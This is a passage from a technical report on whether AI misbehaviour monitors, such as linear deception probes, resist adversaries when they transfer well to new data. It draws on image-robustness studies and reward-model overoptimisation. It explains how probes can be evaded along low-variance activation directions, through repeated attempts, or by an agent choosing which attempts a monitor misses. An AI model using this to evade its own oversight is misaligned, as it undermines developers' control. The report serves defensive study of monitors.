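More complex monitors have curved boundaries, so the formula may not hold for them. Fawzi and colleagues prove that the factor of √(n/m) still applies approximately if the boundary is flat enough near the case being examined. They also measured the distances for four image classifiers, limiting the adversary to as few as one direction in a hundred. The average distance was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted distance.

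Ford and colleagues tested the noise formula on networks trained on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network erred 1% of the time and then searched for the nearest error. Most results were close to the formula's prediction for a linear classifier. The largest departure came from an adversarially trained network, whose nearest errors were farther away than the formula predicts.

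For an individual image, the nearest error can be closer than the error rate in noise implies. With noise added, one network mislabelled a photograph of a panda as a miniature poodle 0.1% of the time, which implies an error of that kind at a distance of 0.246. The search found one at 0.189, and another with a different wrong label at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance predicted for the poodle.

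The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality limits how far away errors can be, given how often they occur under noise. Suppose noisy copies of an image fall into a set of errors with probability μ, where μ is below one half. Whatever the set's shape, at least half of the noisy copies then lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary reaches this limit, so no other shape can do better. The theorem concerns distances from noisy images, which is why the adversarially trained network could exceed the formula when Ford and colleagues measured from clean images.

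The five networks checked against the bound were already close to it, so the only way to gain much more distance was to make fewer errors under noise. Doubling the distance from 2.33σ to 4.65σ would require cutting the error rate from 1% to less than two in a million, which a test with a few thousand cases could not confirm.

Still, these results give some support to the intervention claim, that a change which improves performance on shifted data also improves resistance to adversaries. Training on noisy images moderately improved the networks' resistance to adversaries, and adversarial training improved accuracy under noise. On one type of noise, adversarial training raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 59.3% to 82.8%. Ford and colleagues also tested several published defences that other researchers had already broken. None had improved accuracy under noise, so a quick noise test would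 have revealed their weakness.

The benefit did not extend to every shift. On images with severely reduced contrast, the adversarially trained network was 55% accurate, compared with 85% for the ordinary one. On a simpler dataset of handwritten digits, an adversarially trained network resisted small deliberate changes but was only 78.2% accurate under noise, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Noise is an unusual shift because it moves a case slightly in every direction at once, whereas new transcripts from users or agents move activations a long way in some directions and hardly at all in thousands of others.

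### Two probes that look the same on ordinary data

In a simple example, two probes detect harmful cases from two activations. The first activation has variance 1 across all cases. It averages 0.8 in harmful cases and −0.8 in harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 0.6 within each group. The second activation is unrelated to harm and has variance 0.0001, a standard deviation of 0.01. One probe has weights (1, 0), so it ignores the second activation, and the other has weights (1, 5). Both flag any case that scores above zero.

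The probes' scores on ordinary data have a correlation of 1/√1.0025, or 0.999, which is the Mahalanobis cosine between the probes' weights. But the standard cosine between the weights is 1/√26, or 0.196, so they point in very different directions.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, set out the standard formula for the AUROC of a probe when its scores within each group are Gaussian:

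AUROC = Φ(s/√2), where s = (w · δ) / √(wᵀSw).

Here δ is the difference between the average harmful case and the average harmless one, and S is the covariance within the groups. Nothing else about the probe affects its AUROC. For the two probes in the example, the formula and simple geometry give the following.

| | Weights (1, 0) | Weights (1, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on ordinary data | 0.970 | 0.970 |
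| Miss rate on ordinary data | 9.1% | 9.2% |
| Smallest push that hides the average harmful case | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| AUROC if the second activation's standard deviation rises to 1 | 0.970 | 0.589 |

To hide the average harmful case from the first probe, an adversary must move it halfway to the average harmless case. If the first activation tracks the harm, the adversary must give up much of what it wanted. Evading the second probe takes a push about a fifth as large, nearly all of it on the second activation. The first activation drops only from 0.80 to 0.77, so the case remains about as harmful as before. The second moves by 0.15, which is 15 of its standard deviations, and no realistic sample of ordinary data would contain such a case. A developer would need tens of thousands of labelled examples to notice the difference in the probes' miss rates, and even then could not infer from it how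 much they differ in resistance.

This refutes the strongest claim, that good transfer guarantees resistance, at least for an adversary that can set activations. But the last row of the table shows that the weaker probe fails the transfer test badly if the new dataset varies along the second activation. Varied test data can therefore expose this kind of weakness and is worth collecting. However, an actual probe may have thousands of such directions, and the developer does not know which ones an adversary can reach. If the probe is linear, she can at least calculate the distance to the boundary from the weights, without running a test.

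Ordinary training might never produce a probe like the second one. Tanay and Griffin show that such a probe exists whenever the data have directions of low variance, because any linear boundary can be tilted along those directions until tiny changes cross it, with almost no effect on accuracy. When they trained linear classifiers to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s, whether training found such a boundary depended on regularisation, a penalty on large weights. With a strong penalty, the weights pointed almost exactly from the average image of one digit to the average image of the other, while a weak penalty left them nearly perpendicular to that direction. The weak penalty also raised the error rate on test images, so an ordinary test gave some warning.

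Rescaling the data first so that every direction had the same variance, a common preparation step, removed that warning. The penalty no longer discouraged weights on directions that had originally varied very little. The classifier had a test error of 1.5%, slightly better than without rescaling, yet a change of around 10⁻¹⁸ could flip its classification. This figure is so small because rescaling had magnified rounding errors. Random changes could also fool this classifier. A developer who rescales activations before training a probe risks a milder version of the same problem.

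Tanay and Griffin also describe a case in which the problem does not arise. The left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was entirely black or entirely white, depending on the image's class. A linear classifier trained on these images learned to ignore the left half. Changing its classification of an image required changing the shade of the right half until the image really was closer to the other class. An adversary could escape a deception probe with this property only by becoming less deceptive.

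### Errors within the data's range and outside it

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, looked for the same division in neural networks. They wrote a program that generates images of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, with random shifts, rotations and changes of shape, so they knew exactly which images the data could contain. They trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 of these images and attacked each network in two ways. One attack changed the pixels freely, up to a limit. The other changed only the program's settings, such as the angle of the letter, so the result was always an image the program could have produced.

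With more training data, the networks had lower test error and the attack through the program's settings succeeded less often. The free attack succeeded about as often as before, except against adversarially trained networks. When Stutz and colleagues looked for the image closest to each of the free attack's images that the program could generate, they nearly always found the original, which showed that the attack had left the data's range almost at right angles. They found similar patterns with real images of handwritten characters, clothes and faces. The link between test error and the success of attacks within the range was weaker for clothes, where they had to approximate the range with a generative model.

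The positive half of this finding is partly true by definition, since a large enough test would eventually include any error within the data's range. The negative half is more informative, because most developers would try to improve a monitor by collecting more data of the same kind, and here that gave almost no protection against an adversary that could leave the range. Stutz and colleagues varied the amount of data but kept the network design fixed, and they point out that different designs and training methods may differ in both generalisation and resistance. Their result therefore counts against collecting more data as a way to resist such an adversary, but it does not settle whether monitors that generalise better also tend to resist better.

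Errors under noise predicted the distance to an adversary's error in one study, but errors on test images did not in the other. This is probably because noise moves an image outside the data's range in all directions at once, so a noise test samples the region where the free attack operates. Tests on clean images do not sample that region. Transfer tests for monitors are more like tests on clean images, because their transcripts come from models and users behaving in ordinary, if unfamiliar, ways.

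The survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) explains that random cross-sections of the input space around an image can be misleading. In most of them, the network's decision boundary appears far away, even though it is nearly always very close in some direction.

### Many attempts at one per cent each

Repeated attempts, as well as distance, can separate the worst case from the average. An adversary may be able to try again even if it learns nothing from its failures. If a monitor detects 99% of harmful requests and attempts are independent, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so at least one succeeds about 63% of the time.

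A monitor with a 1% miss rate might have a 1% chance of missing each request, or it might always miss the same 1% of requests and always catch the rest. In the second case, repeating a caught request will never get it past the monitor. Intermediate cases are also possible.

| Where the misses fall | Success in one attempt | Success within 100 attempts at the same request |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor misses every request 1% of the time | 1% | 63% |
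| It misses a tenth of requests 10% of the time and always catches the others | 1% | 10% |
| It always misses 1% of requests and always catches the others | 1% | 1% |

A test that tries each request once gives the same result in all three situations. To tell them apart, the developer has to try the same requests repeatedly, in different wordings or with fresh responses from the model. (Sending exactly the same text to a probe normally produces the same score, so an adversary also needs some such variation.)

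Research on language models' own behaviour suggests that the intermediate case is common. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines repeated attempts to solve mathematics problems and to get models to comply with harmful requests. For any one problem or request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average of this chance over many problems or requests usually shrinks much more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts, because some have very low success rates and account for most of the remaining failures. One model, Llama 3 8B, had no such group of very hard requests, and its average did not follow a power law. An average over requests is therefore not enough to predict what repeated attempts will achieve.

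The third row of the table looks safe only because the adversary sticks to one request. If it instead tries 100 different, independently chosen requests that would serve it equally well, the chance that the monitor always misses at least one of them is again 63%. This is worse for the developer than a lucky attempt in the first row, because the adversary can keep using the request it has found. In practice, adversaries also learn from their failures, so their chance of success is higher than 63%.

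Other parts of the system can limit the number of attempts. If a provider closes an account after five flags, a user facing a monitor like the one in the first row has a 4.9% chance of succeeding before closure, unless the user can open more accounts. An AI agent that loses its deployment after one flagged attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding if it picks its moment at random. It would do better if it could recognise in advance which attempts the monitor tends to miss.

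Researchers can forecast rare failures from small tests under certain conditions. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates each query's risk, which is the probability that a model's response to it is harmful. If F(τ) is the share of queries with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries has a risk above τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. The experiment used 7,725 queries made by paraphrasing 309 originals. Forecasts from the 30% used for evaluation matched the results well on the other 70%, which represented deployment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates to deployments up to a thousand times larger than the evaluation.

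A developer could apply the same methods to a monitor's misses to estimate what to expect from a much larger number of ordinary users, which a simple average does not show. But both methods assume that future queries come from the same source as the test queries, and an adversary's queries come from a different source. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* does not study such shifts, and treats optimising for rare behaviours during evaluation as a separate approach.

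### Adversaries that cannot set activations

The geometric argument assumes an adversary that can move activations to any point. A user can only type text, and most points in activation space may not correspond to any text. This is the most serious objection to applying the argument to probes, and one version of it has now been proved.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, study steering, in which a researcher adds a chosen vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They prove that, with probability 1, no prompt produces exactly the same activations as a steered model. This is basically because prompts are sequences of tokens that could all be listed, so they can produce only a scattering of points in a space where activations can vary continuously. In experiments on three small models, a search could recover a prompt from its ordinary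 activations but found no match for steered activations, even at the first token.

The same study has evidence that a model's resistance to changes to its activations is separate from its resistance to text attacks. A simple text attack made Llama 3 8B comply with 93% of harmful requests, and steering made it comply with 99%. After training designed to withstand changes to the activations, the text attack succeeded 0% of the time, but steering still succeeded 91% of the time. These attacks targeted the model's refusals rather than a monitor, but they suggest that a probe that looks very weak against direct changes to the activations it reads might hold up reasonably well against users.

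The proof offers less protection than it seems to. An adversary can evade a linear probe without reproducing any particular set of activations, because any point on the harmless side of the boundary will do, and that side is half of the entire space. Scattered points also need not leave large gaps. Fractions are scattered among the real numbers in the same sense, yet there is one as close as you like to any number. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close prompts can come to steered activations. In one of their experiments, text prompts overcame a model's refusals more often as their activations moved farther from the steered ones, so text can achieve a similar result with different activations.

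Text may also keep activations within the directions that vary in ordinary data. That would help, because in experiments by Stutz and colleagues, more data improved resistance to attacks that stayed within the data's range. But by the earlier calculation, even an adversary confined to 100 such directions could push activations into an error that is only about a quarter as far away as typical noise moves them. An adversary can also write text that no ordinary user would, which might move activations along directions that no transfer dataset covers.

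The objection does make distance less informative. Image researchers limit attacks to small changes so that the picture still looks the same, but a user can rewrite a whole request as long as the answer is still useful. A large distance to the boundary therefore doesn't guarantee safety, and a short one isn't necessarily dangerous if no useful text crosses it. The geometry does show that two probes can have the same transfer results and very different weaknesses. Only testing with attacks the real adversary could carry out can show whether those weaknesses are exploitable.

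Distances in activation space have no direct meaning for a prompted monitor, because it reads text. But the calculation about repeated attempts applies unchanged, since it depends only on how the misses are distributed.

The geometric argument applies most directly when the adversary is training. The proof about prompts assumes that the model's weights are fixed, so it does not cover training, which changes them. If the training objective includes a linear probe's score, the direction that lowers the score fastest is also the shortest path to the probe's decision boundary. However, the model's internal features may be hard to change because it must still perform its task.

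## Image classifiers measured on both kinds of robustness

Two classifiers that perform equally well on new data can perform very differently against an adversary, but we cannot work out from geometry how common this is among the classifiers people build. Images are the only domain in which researchers have tested hundreds of classifiers in both ways, mostly using ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories.

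### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, including 78 standard ones, 86 built with some technique for improving robustness, and 30 trained on much more data than usual. Four of the natural shifts replace the usual test set with a new one. ImageNetV2 repeats the original collection procedure, ObjectNet shows household objects at unusual angles and against varied backgrounds, and the other two consist of frames from videos.

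A standard model's accuracy on ImageNet predicts its accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. To set this effect aside, Taori and colleagues measure effective robustness, the accuracy under shift beyond what accuracy on the original test set would lead one to expect:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁(f) is model f's accuracy on the original test set and acc₂(f) is its accuracy on the shifted one. The function β gives the shifted accuracy expected from the trend among standard models. This trend is a straight line fitted after converting each accuracy p to log(p/(1 − p)).

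Suppose model A scores 80% on the original images and 75% on the shifted ones, while model B scores 90% and 76%. Model B is slightly more accurate on the shifted images. But if standard models that score 80% on the original images typically fall to 68% on the shifted ones, and those that score 90% fall to 80%, then A's effective robustness is +7 percentage points and B's is −4.

A technique can raise effective robustness and still be useless, because lowering a model's original accuracy also lowers its expected accuracy under shift. Taori and colleagues check for this with relative robustness, which is the model's accuracy on the shifted images with the technique minus its accuracy on them without it.

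They then compared effective robustness on the natural shifts with robustness to two kinds of artificial change, corruptions and adversarial attacks. The corruptions include blur, noise and simulated fog. The attacks used full access to the model to search for tiny changes that would make it misclassify an image, such as altering each colour value by at most 2 steps out of 255. The table shows the correlations across the non-standard models.

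| Natural shift | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| Video frames (ImageNet-Vid) | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Video frames (YouTube-BB) | 0.52 | 0.36 |

Robustness to attacks accounts for about 13% of the variation in effective robustness on the shift where their correlation is largest, at 0.36. On ObjectNet, models that resisted attacks better did slightly worse.

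Taori and colleagues asked whether artificial tests, which are easy to run, could replace tests on natural shifts. A developer of monitors wants to make the reverse prediction, from transfer results to resistance against attacks. A correlation is the same in both directions, so these figures are equally strong evidence against the claim that classifiers that transfer better also resist attacks better. We can't tell from them whether transfer guarantees resistance, or whether a change that improves one also improves the other.

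Effective robustness subtracts the effect of general accuracy, so the correlations also leave out any link between the two qualities that comes from accuracy. A much better monitor might still outperform a poor one on every test. The correlations are more relevant to a developer choosing between monitors that do about equally well on their original test data.

### Worst frames and filtered photographs

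Robustness to attacks was associated with one kind of natural robustness. The test for it gives a classifier a video frame and up to ten neighbouring frames on each side, then scores it on the frame it classifies worst. Adversarially trained models, which are trained on images altered to fool them, had an average effective robustness of 6.7 percentage points on one set of videos and 4.9 on the other. But their relative robustness was usually negative. Adversarial training reduced the worst-frame accuracy of ResNet-50 models, a widely used design, by an average of 8.5 points on the first set and 0.7 on the second.

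The exception makes sense because the test, though it uses natural images, takes the maximum error over a small set of variants, as an attack success rate does. A developer could score a monitor's transfer test the same way, by rewording each harmful request several times and counting it as missed if any version gets past the monitor. The video results suggest that this score would be more informative about resistance than the usual average, though a handful of rewordings is still a very weak search.

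Selecting hard cases in advance did not have the same effect. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a particular ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models less accurate than that ResNet-50 did little better than chance on them, but among more accurate models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues found no correlation between effective robustness on this set and robustness to attacks. They compare it to Swag, a language test of common-sense inference that had been filtered against existing models. The best model scored 59% when Swag was published, and a new model reached 86% two months later. Transcripts collected because they fooled one monitor may likewise become easy for later monitors.

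### More and more varied training data

Only training on larger and more diverse datasets helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. In the best case on ImageNetV2, a model trained with 300 million additional images lost 7.5 points of accuracy instead of the expected 8.6. Another model trained on the same images showed no gain. The number of images does not seem to explain the gains, at least at smaller scales, because cutting the standard training set by a factor of up to 32 reduced accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged.

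Later models trained on images from the web improved much more. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match hundreds of millions of images with their captions. It can classify a photograph without training on ImageNet, by comparing the photograph with a short description of each category. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compared CLIP models with standard ImageNet models of the same design on seven natural shifts and under ten common attacks. The table gives some of the accuracies for one design, ViT-B/16.

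| Test | Standard model | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet images | 84.2% | 66.9% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons, sculptures) | 50.9% | 77.8% |
| ObjectNet | 51.1% | 53.5% |
| ImageNetV2 | 74.1% | 62.5% |
| Attack computed on a different model | 78.9% | 62.7% |
| Black-box attack that queries the model | 75.5% | 42.8% |
| White-box attack with full access | 0.7% | 0.0% |

CLIP does far better on ImageNet-R despite being much less accurate on ordinary ImageNet images. Its ImageNet-R score can exceed its ImageNet accuracy because ImageNet-R has only 200 categories. CLIP has the higher raw accuracy on only three of the seven natural shifts, but its effective robustness is still better because its ImageNet accuracy is so much lower to begin with.

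CLIP's lower starting accuracy also makes it look weaker under attack than it is. Under the black-box attack, the standard model keeps about 90% of its original accuracy and CLIP keeps about 64%. This gap is smaller than the raw figures suggest but still large. The standard model also did better than CLIP under this attack in the other three designs that Wang and colleagues compared.

When the attack was computed on a different model, both classifiers kept about 94%. CLIP's disadvantage appeared only when the adversary could search against the classifier itself, so a developer who tested the two with a fixed set of altered images would have concluded that they were equally resistant. The white-box attack doesn't help choose between them either, because it defeats both almost completely. It does show that generalising to new kinds of image doesn't guarantee resistance to attack, since a model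 that copes well with paintings and cartoons got every attacked image wrong.

Some of CLIP's weakness comes from its ability to read text in images, which also makes it flexible. Wang and colleagues wrote the name of a wrong category on each photograph, and CLIP gave the written answer 25% of the time, compared with 0.02% for the standard model. A monitor built on a more capable language model may generalise better for similar reasons, but may also respond to things in a transcript that a simpler monitor would ignore.

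CLIP's success on natural shifts may partly reflect overlap between the test images and its training data. When Wang and colleagues removed test images that closely resembled images in a public dataset that was part of CLIP's training data, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNetV2 fell. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *LAION-C* that web images already contain so much blur and compression that the standard corruption tests are no longer new to models trained on them. A good score on a test set that has leaked into the training data isn't evidence of transfer, so it can't help much in judging whether transfer predicts resistance. Monitors built on language models face the same risk, since published deception datasets also end up on the web.

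### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

The 2020 comparison by Taori and colleagues predates CLIP and most of the transformer models that now dominate image classification. The largest update is *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), which covers 326 models. It measures resistance as the share of original accuracy that a model keeps under two common white-box attacks, and robustness to shift as the share it keeps on five sets of unusual images. Some of these sets are natural shifts, such as ImageNet-R and a set of sketches, but others are photographs that researchers restyled or reduced to edges or silhouettes.

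Across all 326 models, the rank correlation between the two kinds of robustness was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). With this many models, that p-value corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.08 in magnitude. Robustness to corruptions was even less related to resistance to adversaries (p = 0.84).

The overall figure combines opposite trends. Among convolutional networks, the older family of designs, models that coped better with shifted images resisted attacks worse, while among transformers they resisted attacks better. Convolutional networks trained on a larger version of ImageNet did not show the negative trend either. When Hesse and colleagues limited the comparison to a smaller group of models like those in an earlier study, they got a correlation of 0.69. So if a test of a dozen monitors finds that the ones that generalise best are also the hardest to fool, a different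 dozen might show the reverse.

Hesse and colleagues also compared groups of models that differ mainly in their training, which gives more direct evidence on whether improving transfer improves resistance. They repeated these comparisons with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that defeats nearly every model not trained to resist it. The table shows the average share of original accuracy that models keep, before and after each change. The two attack columns come from different tests, so only changes within a column are meaningful.

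| Change in training | Shifted images | Two common attacks | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger ImageNet dataset (transformers) | 0.61 → 0.69 | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.09 → 0.05 |
| Learning first from unlabelled images, then full fine-tuning | 0.58 → 0.73 | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.07 → 0.07 |
| Learning from images and text, as CLIP does | 0.56 → 1.00 | 0.18 → 0.10 | 0.09 → 0.01 |
| Adversarial training | 0.60 → 0.63 | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.04 → 0.68 |

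The first three changes all improved performance on shifted images, and none improved resistance to AutoAttack. The evidence that the larger dataset does harm is weak, because each group had only 16 models and none of the three differences is significant at the usual 5% level. The drop for models that learn from text is clearer under AutoAttack, and it extends the CLIP result to other such models.

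Training first on unlabelled images appeared to improve both generalisation to new data and resistance to attack when classifiers were tested with the two common attacks. The apparent gain in resistance disappeared under AutoAttack, a stronger test. The difference between the two sets of attack results was not statistically conclusive, but a developer who tests a better-generalising monitor only against a weak attack could similarly overestimate its resistance.

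*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models trained on up to 22 billion images and found that ten times more data went with an attack success rate about 3 percentage points lower. But its attacks use no access to the model's internals, and most of them are what this report calls shifts, such as noise, overlaid patterns, corruptions, and the paintings and cartoons of ImageNet-R. The result is therefore little evidence of how the models would fare against an optimising adversary. The paper also shows that protection from known attacks can be narrow. After fine-tuning on images covered with geometric patterns, ResNet-50 models coped with patterns of a different structure but not with patterns in different colours.

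Image classifiers built to resist attacks still lose a lot of accuracy under attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for several of them against AutoAttack, which could change each colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255. One classifier's accuracy fell from 79.1% on ordinary images to 53.1% under attack. Two others both scored 75.3% on ordinary images, but 38.8% and 47.0% under attack.

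### Adversarial training and misleading cues

Most of these comparisons take classifiers that transfer better to new data and test whether they also resist adversaries. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) start with adversarial training and test how the resulting classifiers perform on shifted data. They divide a classifier's inputs into core features, which determine the right answer, and spurious features, which only happen to accompany the right answer in the training data. In a photograph of a seabird, the bird's shape is a core feature and the water behind it is a spurious one.

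They first analyse a linear model that predicts a number from Gaussian features. If its ordinary expected squared error is σ², and an adversary can change the features by up to ε, the expected squared error becomes

σ² + 2√(2/π) · εσ‖θ‖ + ε²‖θ‖²

where θ is the list of the model's weights and ‖θ‖ is a measure of their size. Adversarial training minimises this whole expression, so it favours small weights even at some cost in ordinary error. Which measure of size applies depends on how the adversary's changes are limited.

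Suppose a spurious feature always equals the core feature in the training data. Weights of (1, 0), which use only the core feature, and weights of (½, ½), which use both, give identical predictions on that data. If the adversary's change is limited in overall length, ‖θ‖ is the ordinary length of the weights, which is 1 for the core-only model and 0.71 for the model that uses both features. Adversarial training favours the second model because the adversary has to split its change between two features. But when new data break the link between the features, half of that model's prediction comes from the spurious one.

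If the adversary can instead change every feature by up to ε, ‖θ‖ is the sum of the absolute weights. This sum is 1 for both models, so adversarial training does not favour the shared one. It does favour using the spurious feature if that feature varies on a larger scale. For example, if the spurious feature is always three times the core feature, weights of (0, ⅓) make the same predictions, and their absolute values sum to ⅓ instead of 1.

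Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets. In one test, they measured how much accuracy each model lost when objects were pasted onto random backgrounds instead of backgrounds from the same category. Nine of the ten models trained against attacks with a limited overall length lost more than ordinarily trained models did. The same was true of only five of the ten models trained against attacks with a limited change to each colour value, as the theory suggests. One ResNet-50 trained against large attacks lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50.

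The models also did worse on ObjectNet than their lower ImageNet accuracy would explain. On corrupted images, which blur the object and background alike, they did about as well as expected. So the extra drop in accuracy appeared where the shift broke the link between objects and their usual surroundings.

In another experiment, Moayeri and colleagues added a slight colour tint to small images, choosing the colour so that it usually indicated the image's category. The more reliable the tint, the more accurate the classifier was under attack, provided the test images kept the tint. This seriously complicates the testing of monitors, because an attack test built from familiar data leaves such correlations in place. Suppose acts of sabotage in the training data take more steps than honest work, and an attacker can't easily shorten them. A monitor that relies on length would then resist that attacker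 well, but fail once honest agents started doing longer tasks.

Other studies disagree about whether adversarial training helps or harms accuracy on shifted images. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, tested 55 models and found that adversarial training reduced accuracy on most of their shifted datasets for a given design. Hesse and colleagues found that it made little difference on average. Taori and colleagues found that one adversarially trained model was 5.7 points more accurate on ImageNet-R than the same model without the training.

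These results are probably compatible, because the datasets remove different cues. Adversarially trained models rely more on shape and less on texture, and shape survives in cartoons, sketches and silhouettes. ObjectNet changes the viewpoint and background, so models that rely on familiar surroundings do worse on it. Whether resistance reduces transfer may therefore depend on the particular shift.

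In the theoretical paper *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (January 2026), Wang, Pan and Wang try to determine when each outcome occurs. They study a linear classifier with one core and one spurious feature. They train it on ordinary data, alter the data to make this classifier err, and train a second classifier on the altered data. They then compare the two on new data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the answer.

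The result depends on how often the spurious feature agrees with the right answer in training, and on how cleanly each feature separates the two classes. If the agreement is very strong and the spurious feature separates the classes more cleanly than the core feature, the altered data can make the second classifier worse on the new data. Alterations with a limit on each feature can make it better if the agreement is only moderate, or if the agreement is strong but the core feature separates the classes more cleanly. This is probably because these alterations move both features by the same amount, which does proportionally more damage to the feature that separates the classes less.

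The predictions matched experiments, but only on artificial data with two features. The authors note that it is hard to measure how cleanly a feature separates the classes in real data. A monitor's developer would have the same difficulty and would also need to know which features are spurious. Still, the analysis is a reason not to assume that adversarial training will harm transfer or that it will help.

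### From pixels to transcripts

Image studies can compare hundreds of classifiers because the attacks share a simple limit, such as changing each colour value by at most 4 or 8 steps out of 255. Text has no clear equivalent. Adding the word "not" may make a harmful request harmless, while translating the whole request into another language may leave the harm intact. A study of monitors therefore has to check whether each altered case is still harmful, and limit the adversary in some other way, such as by number of attempts or amount of computation.

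Such limits vary between studies, which makes attack success rates hard to compare. Even with a common budget, rankings can depend on its size. Liu and colleagues describe two earlier studies that disagreed about whether transformers resist attacks better than convolutional networks, and attribute the disagreement to the studies' different budgets. Their remedy is to plot accuracy over a range of budgets. For a monitor, the equivalent would be a plot of the miss rate against the number of attempts the adversary gets.

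White-box attacks on images almost always succeed, but this may also overstate the danger from a user, who can't adjust a prompt as finely as an attacker can adjust an image's more than a hundred thousand colour values. None of these experiments tests an adversary that changes the monitored model itself, as training does.

The statistical lessons from image classifiers also apply to monitors, so researchers would need to compare enough monitors to fit a trend like β. With ten monitors, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. In the table from Taori and colleagues, the strongest correlation between robustness to attacks and robustness to natural shifts was 0.36. Researchers would need about 30 monitors to distinguish a correlation of that size from chance.

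## Training against a learned score: reward models and lie detectors

Training changes the model that produces every later output, whereas an attack on an image classifier changes one picture at a time. Researchers have measured training's effect on a learned score most carefully with reward models. A reward model is a language model fine-tuned to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. It gives each response a score, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a second language model, called the policy, to write responses that score highly. A monitor scores misbehaviour rather than quality, but a developer who trains a model to lower that score is using the monitor as a reward model. In both cases, training finds outputs with good scores, including some that were scored wrongly.

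### Overoptimisation of reward models

Overoptimisation means optimising a learned score so far that the quality it is meant to measure stops improving or falls. Measuring this with human judges would take a very large number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90% of these pairs to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised responses against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

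They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses to a prompt and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, so the policy's weights never change. In reinforcement learning, the weights change step by step to raise the proxy's score. To measure how far either method had moved from the original policy π₀ to the optimised policy π, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

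KL = E[log(π(y) / π₀(y))], with y drawn from π.

It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as responses that used to be rare become common. For best-of-n sampling it works out at log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. Gao and colleagues defined d as the square root of the KL divergence and found that the gold score R, measured from the original policy's average, closely followed these curves:

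best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. A larger α means faster gains at the start, and a larger β means the gains turn into losses sooner.

For n = 100, the KL divergence is 4.61 − 0.99 = 3.62, and d is 1.90. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, so choosing the best of 100 responses puts d at the peak if α is 3.8 times β. The table applies the formula to two invented reward models, both with α = 1.

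| n | KL | d | Gold score if β = 0.25 | Gold score if β = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 | −0.84 |

The first reward model peaks near n = 147 and the second near n = 12. Their results are similar at n = 4, but at n = 1,000 the first still gives nearly its best result, while the second has lost almost all of its gain. In the experiments, the proxy's score kept rising past the peak, so a developer watching only that score would have seen steady progress.

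The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Reinforcement learning moves much further from the original policy for the same gain, so the same d represents different amounts of optimisation in the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of d, the two methods looked much more alike.

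Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they later ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so they held up better. Proxies with more training data also held up better. The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues considered these policies, which were GPT-3 models, too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and they warn that the curves may not hold for models that can.

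Random error in the proxy explains part of the shortfall. Suppose that the proxy's score is the true quality X plus independent noise Z, and that both are normally distributed. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then delivers only part of the apparent gain:

real share of the gain = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

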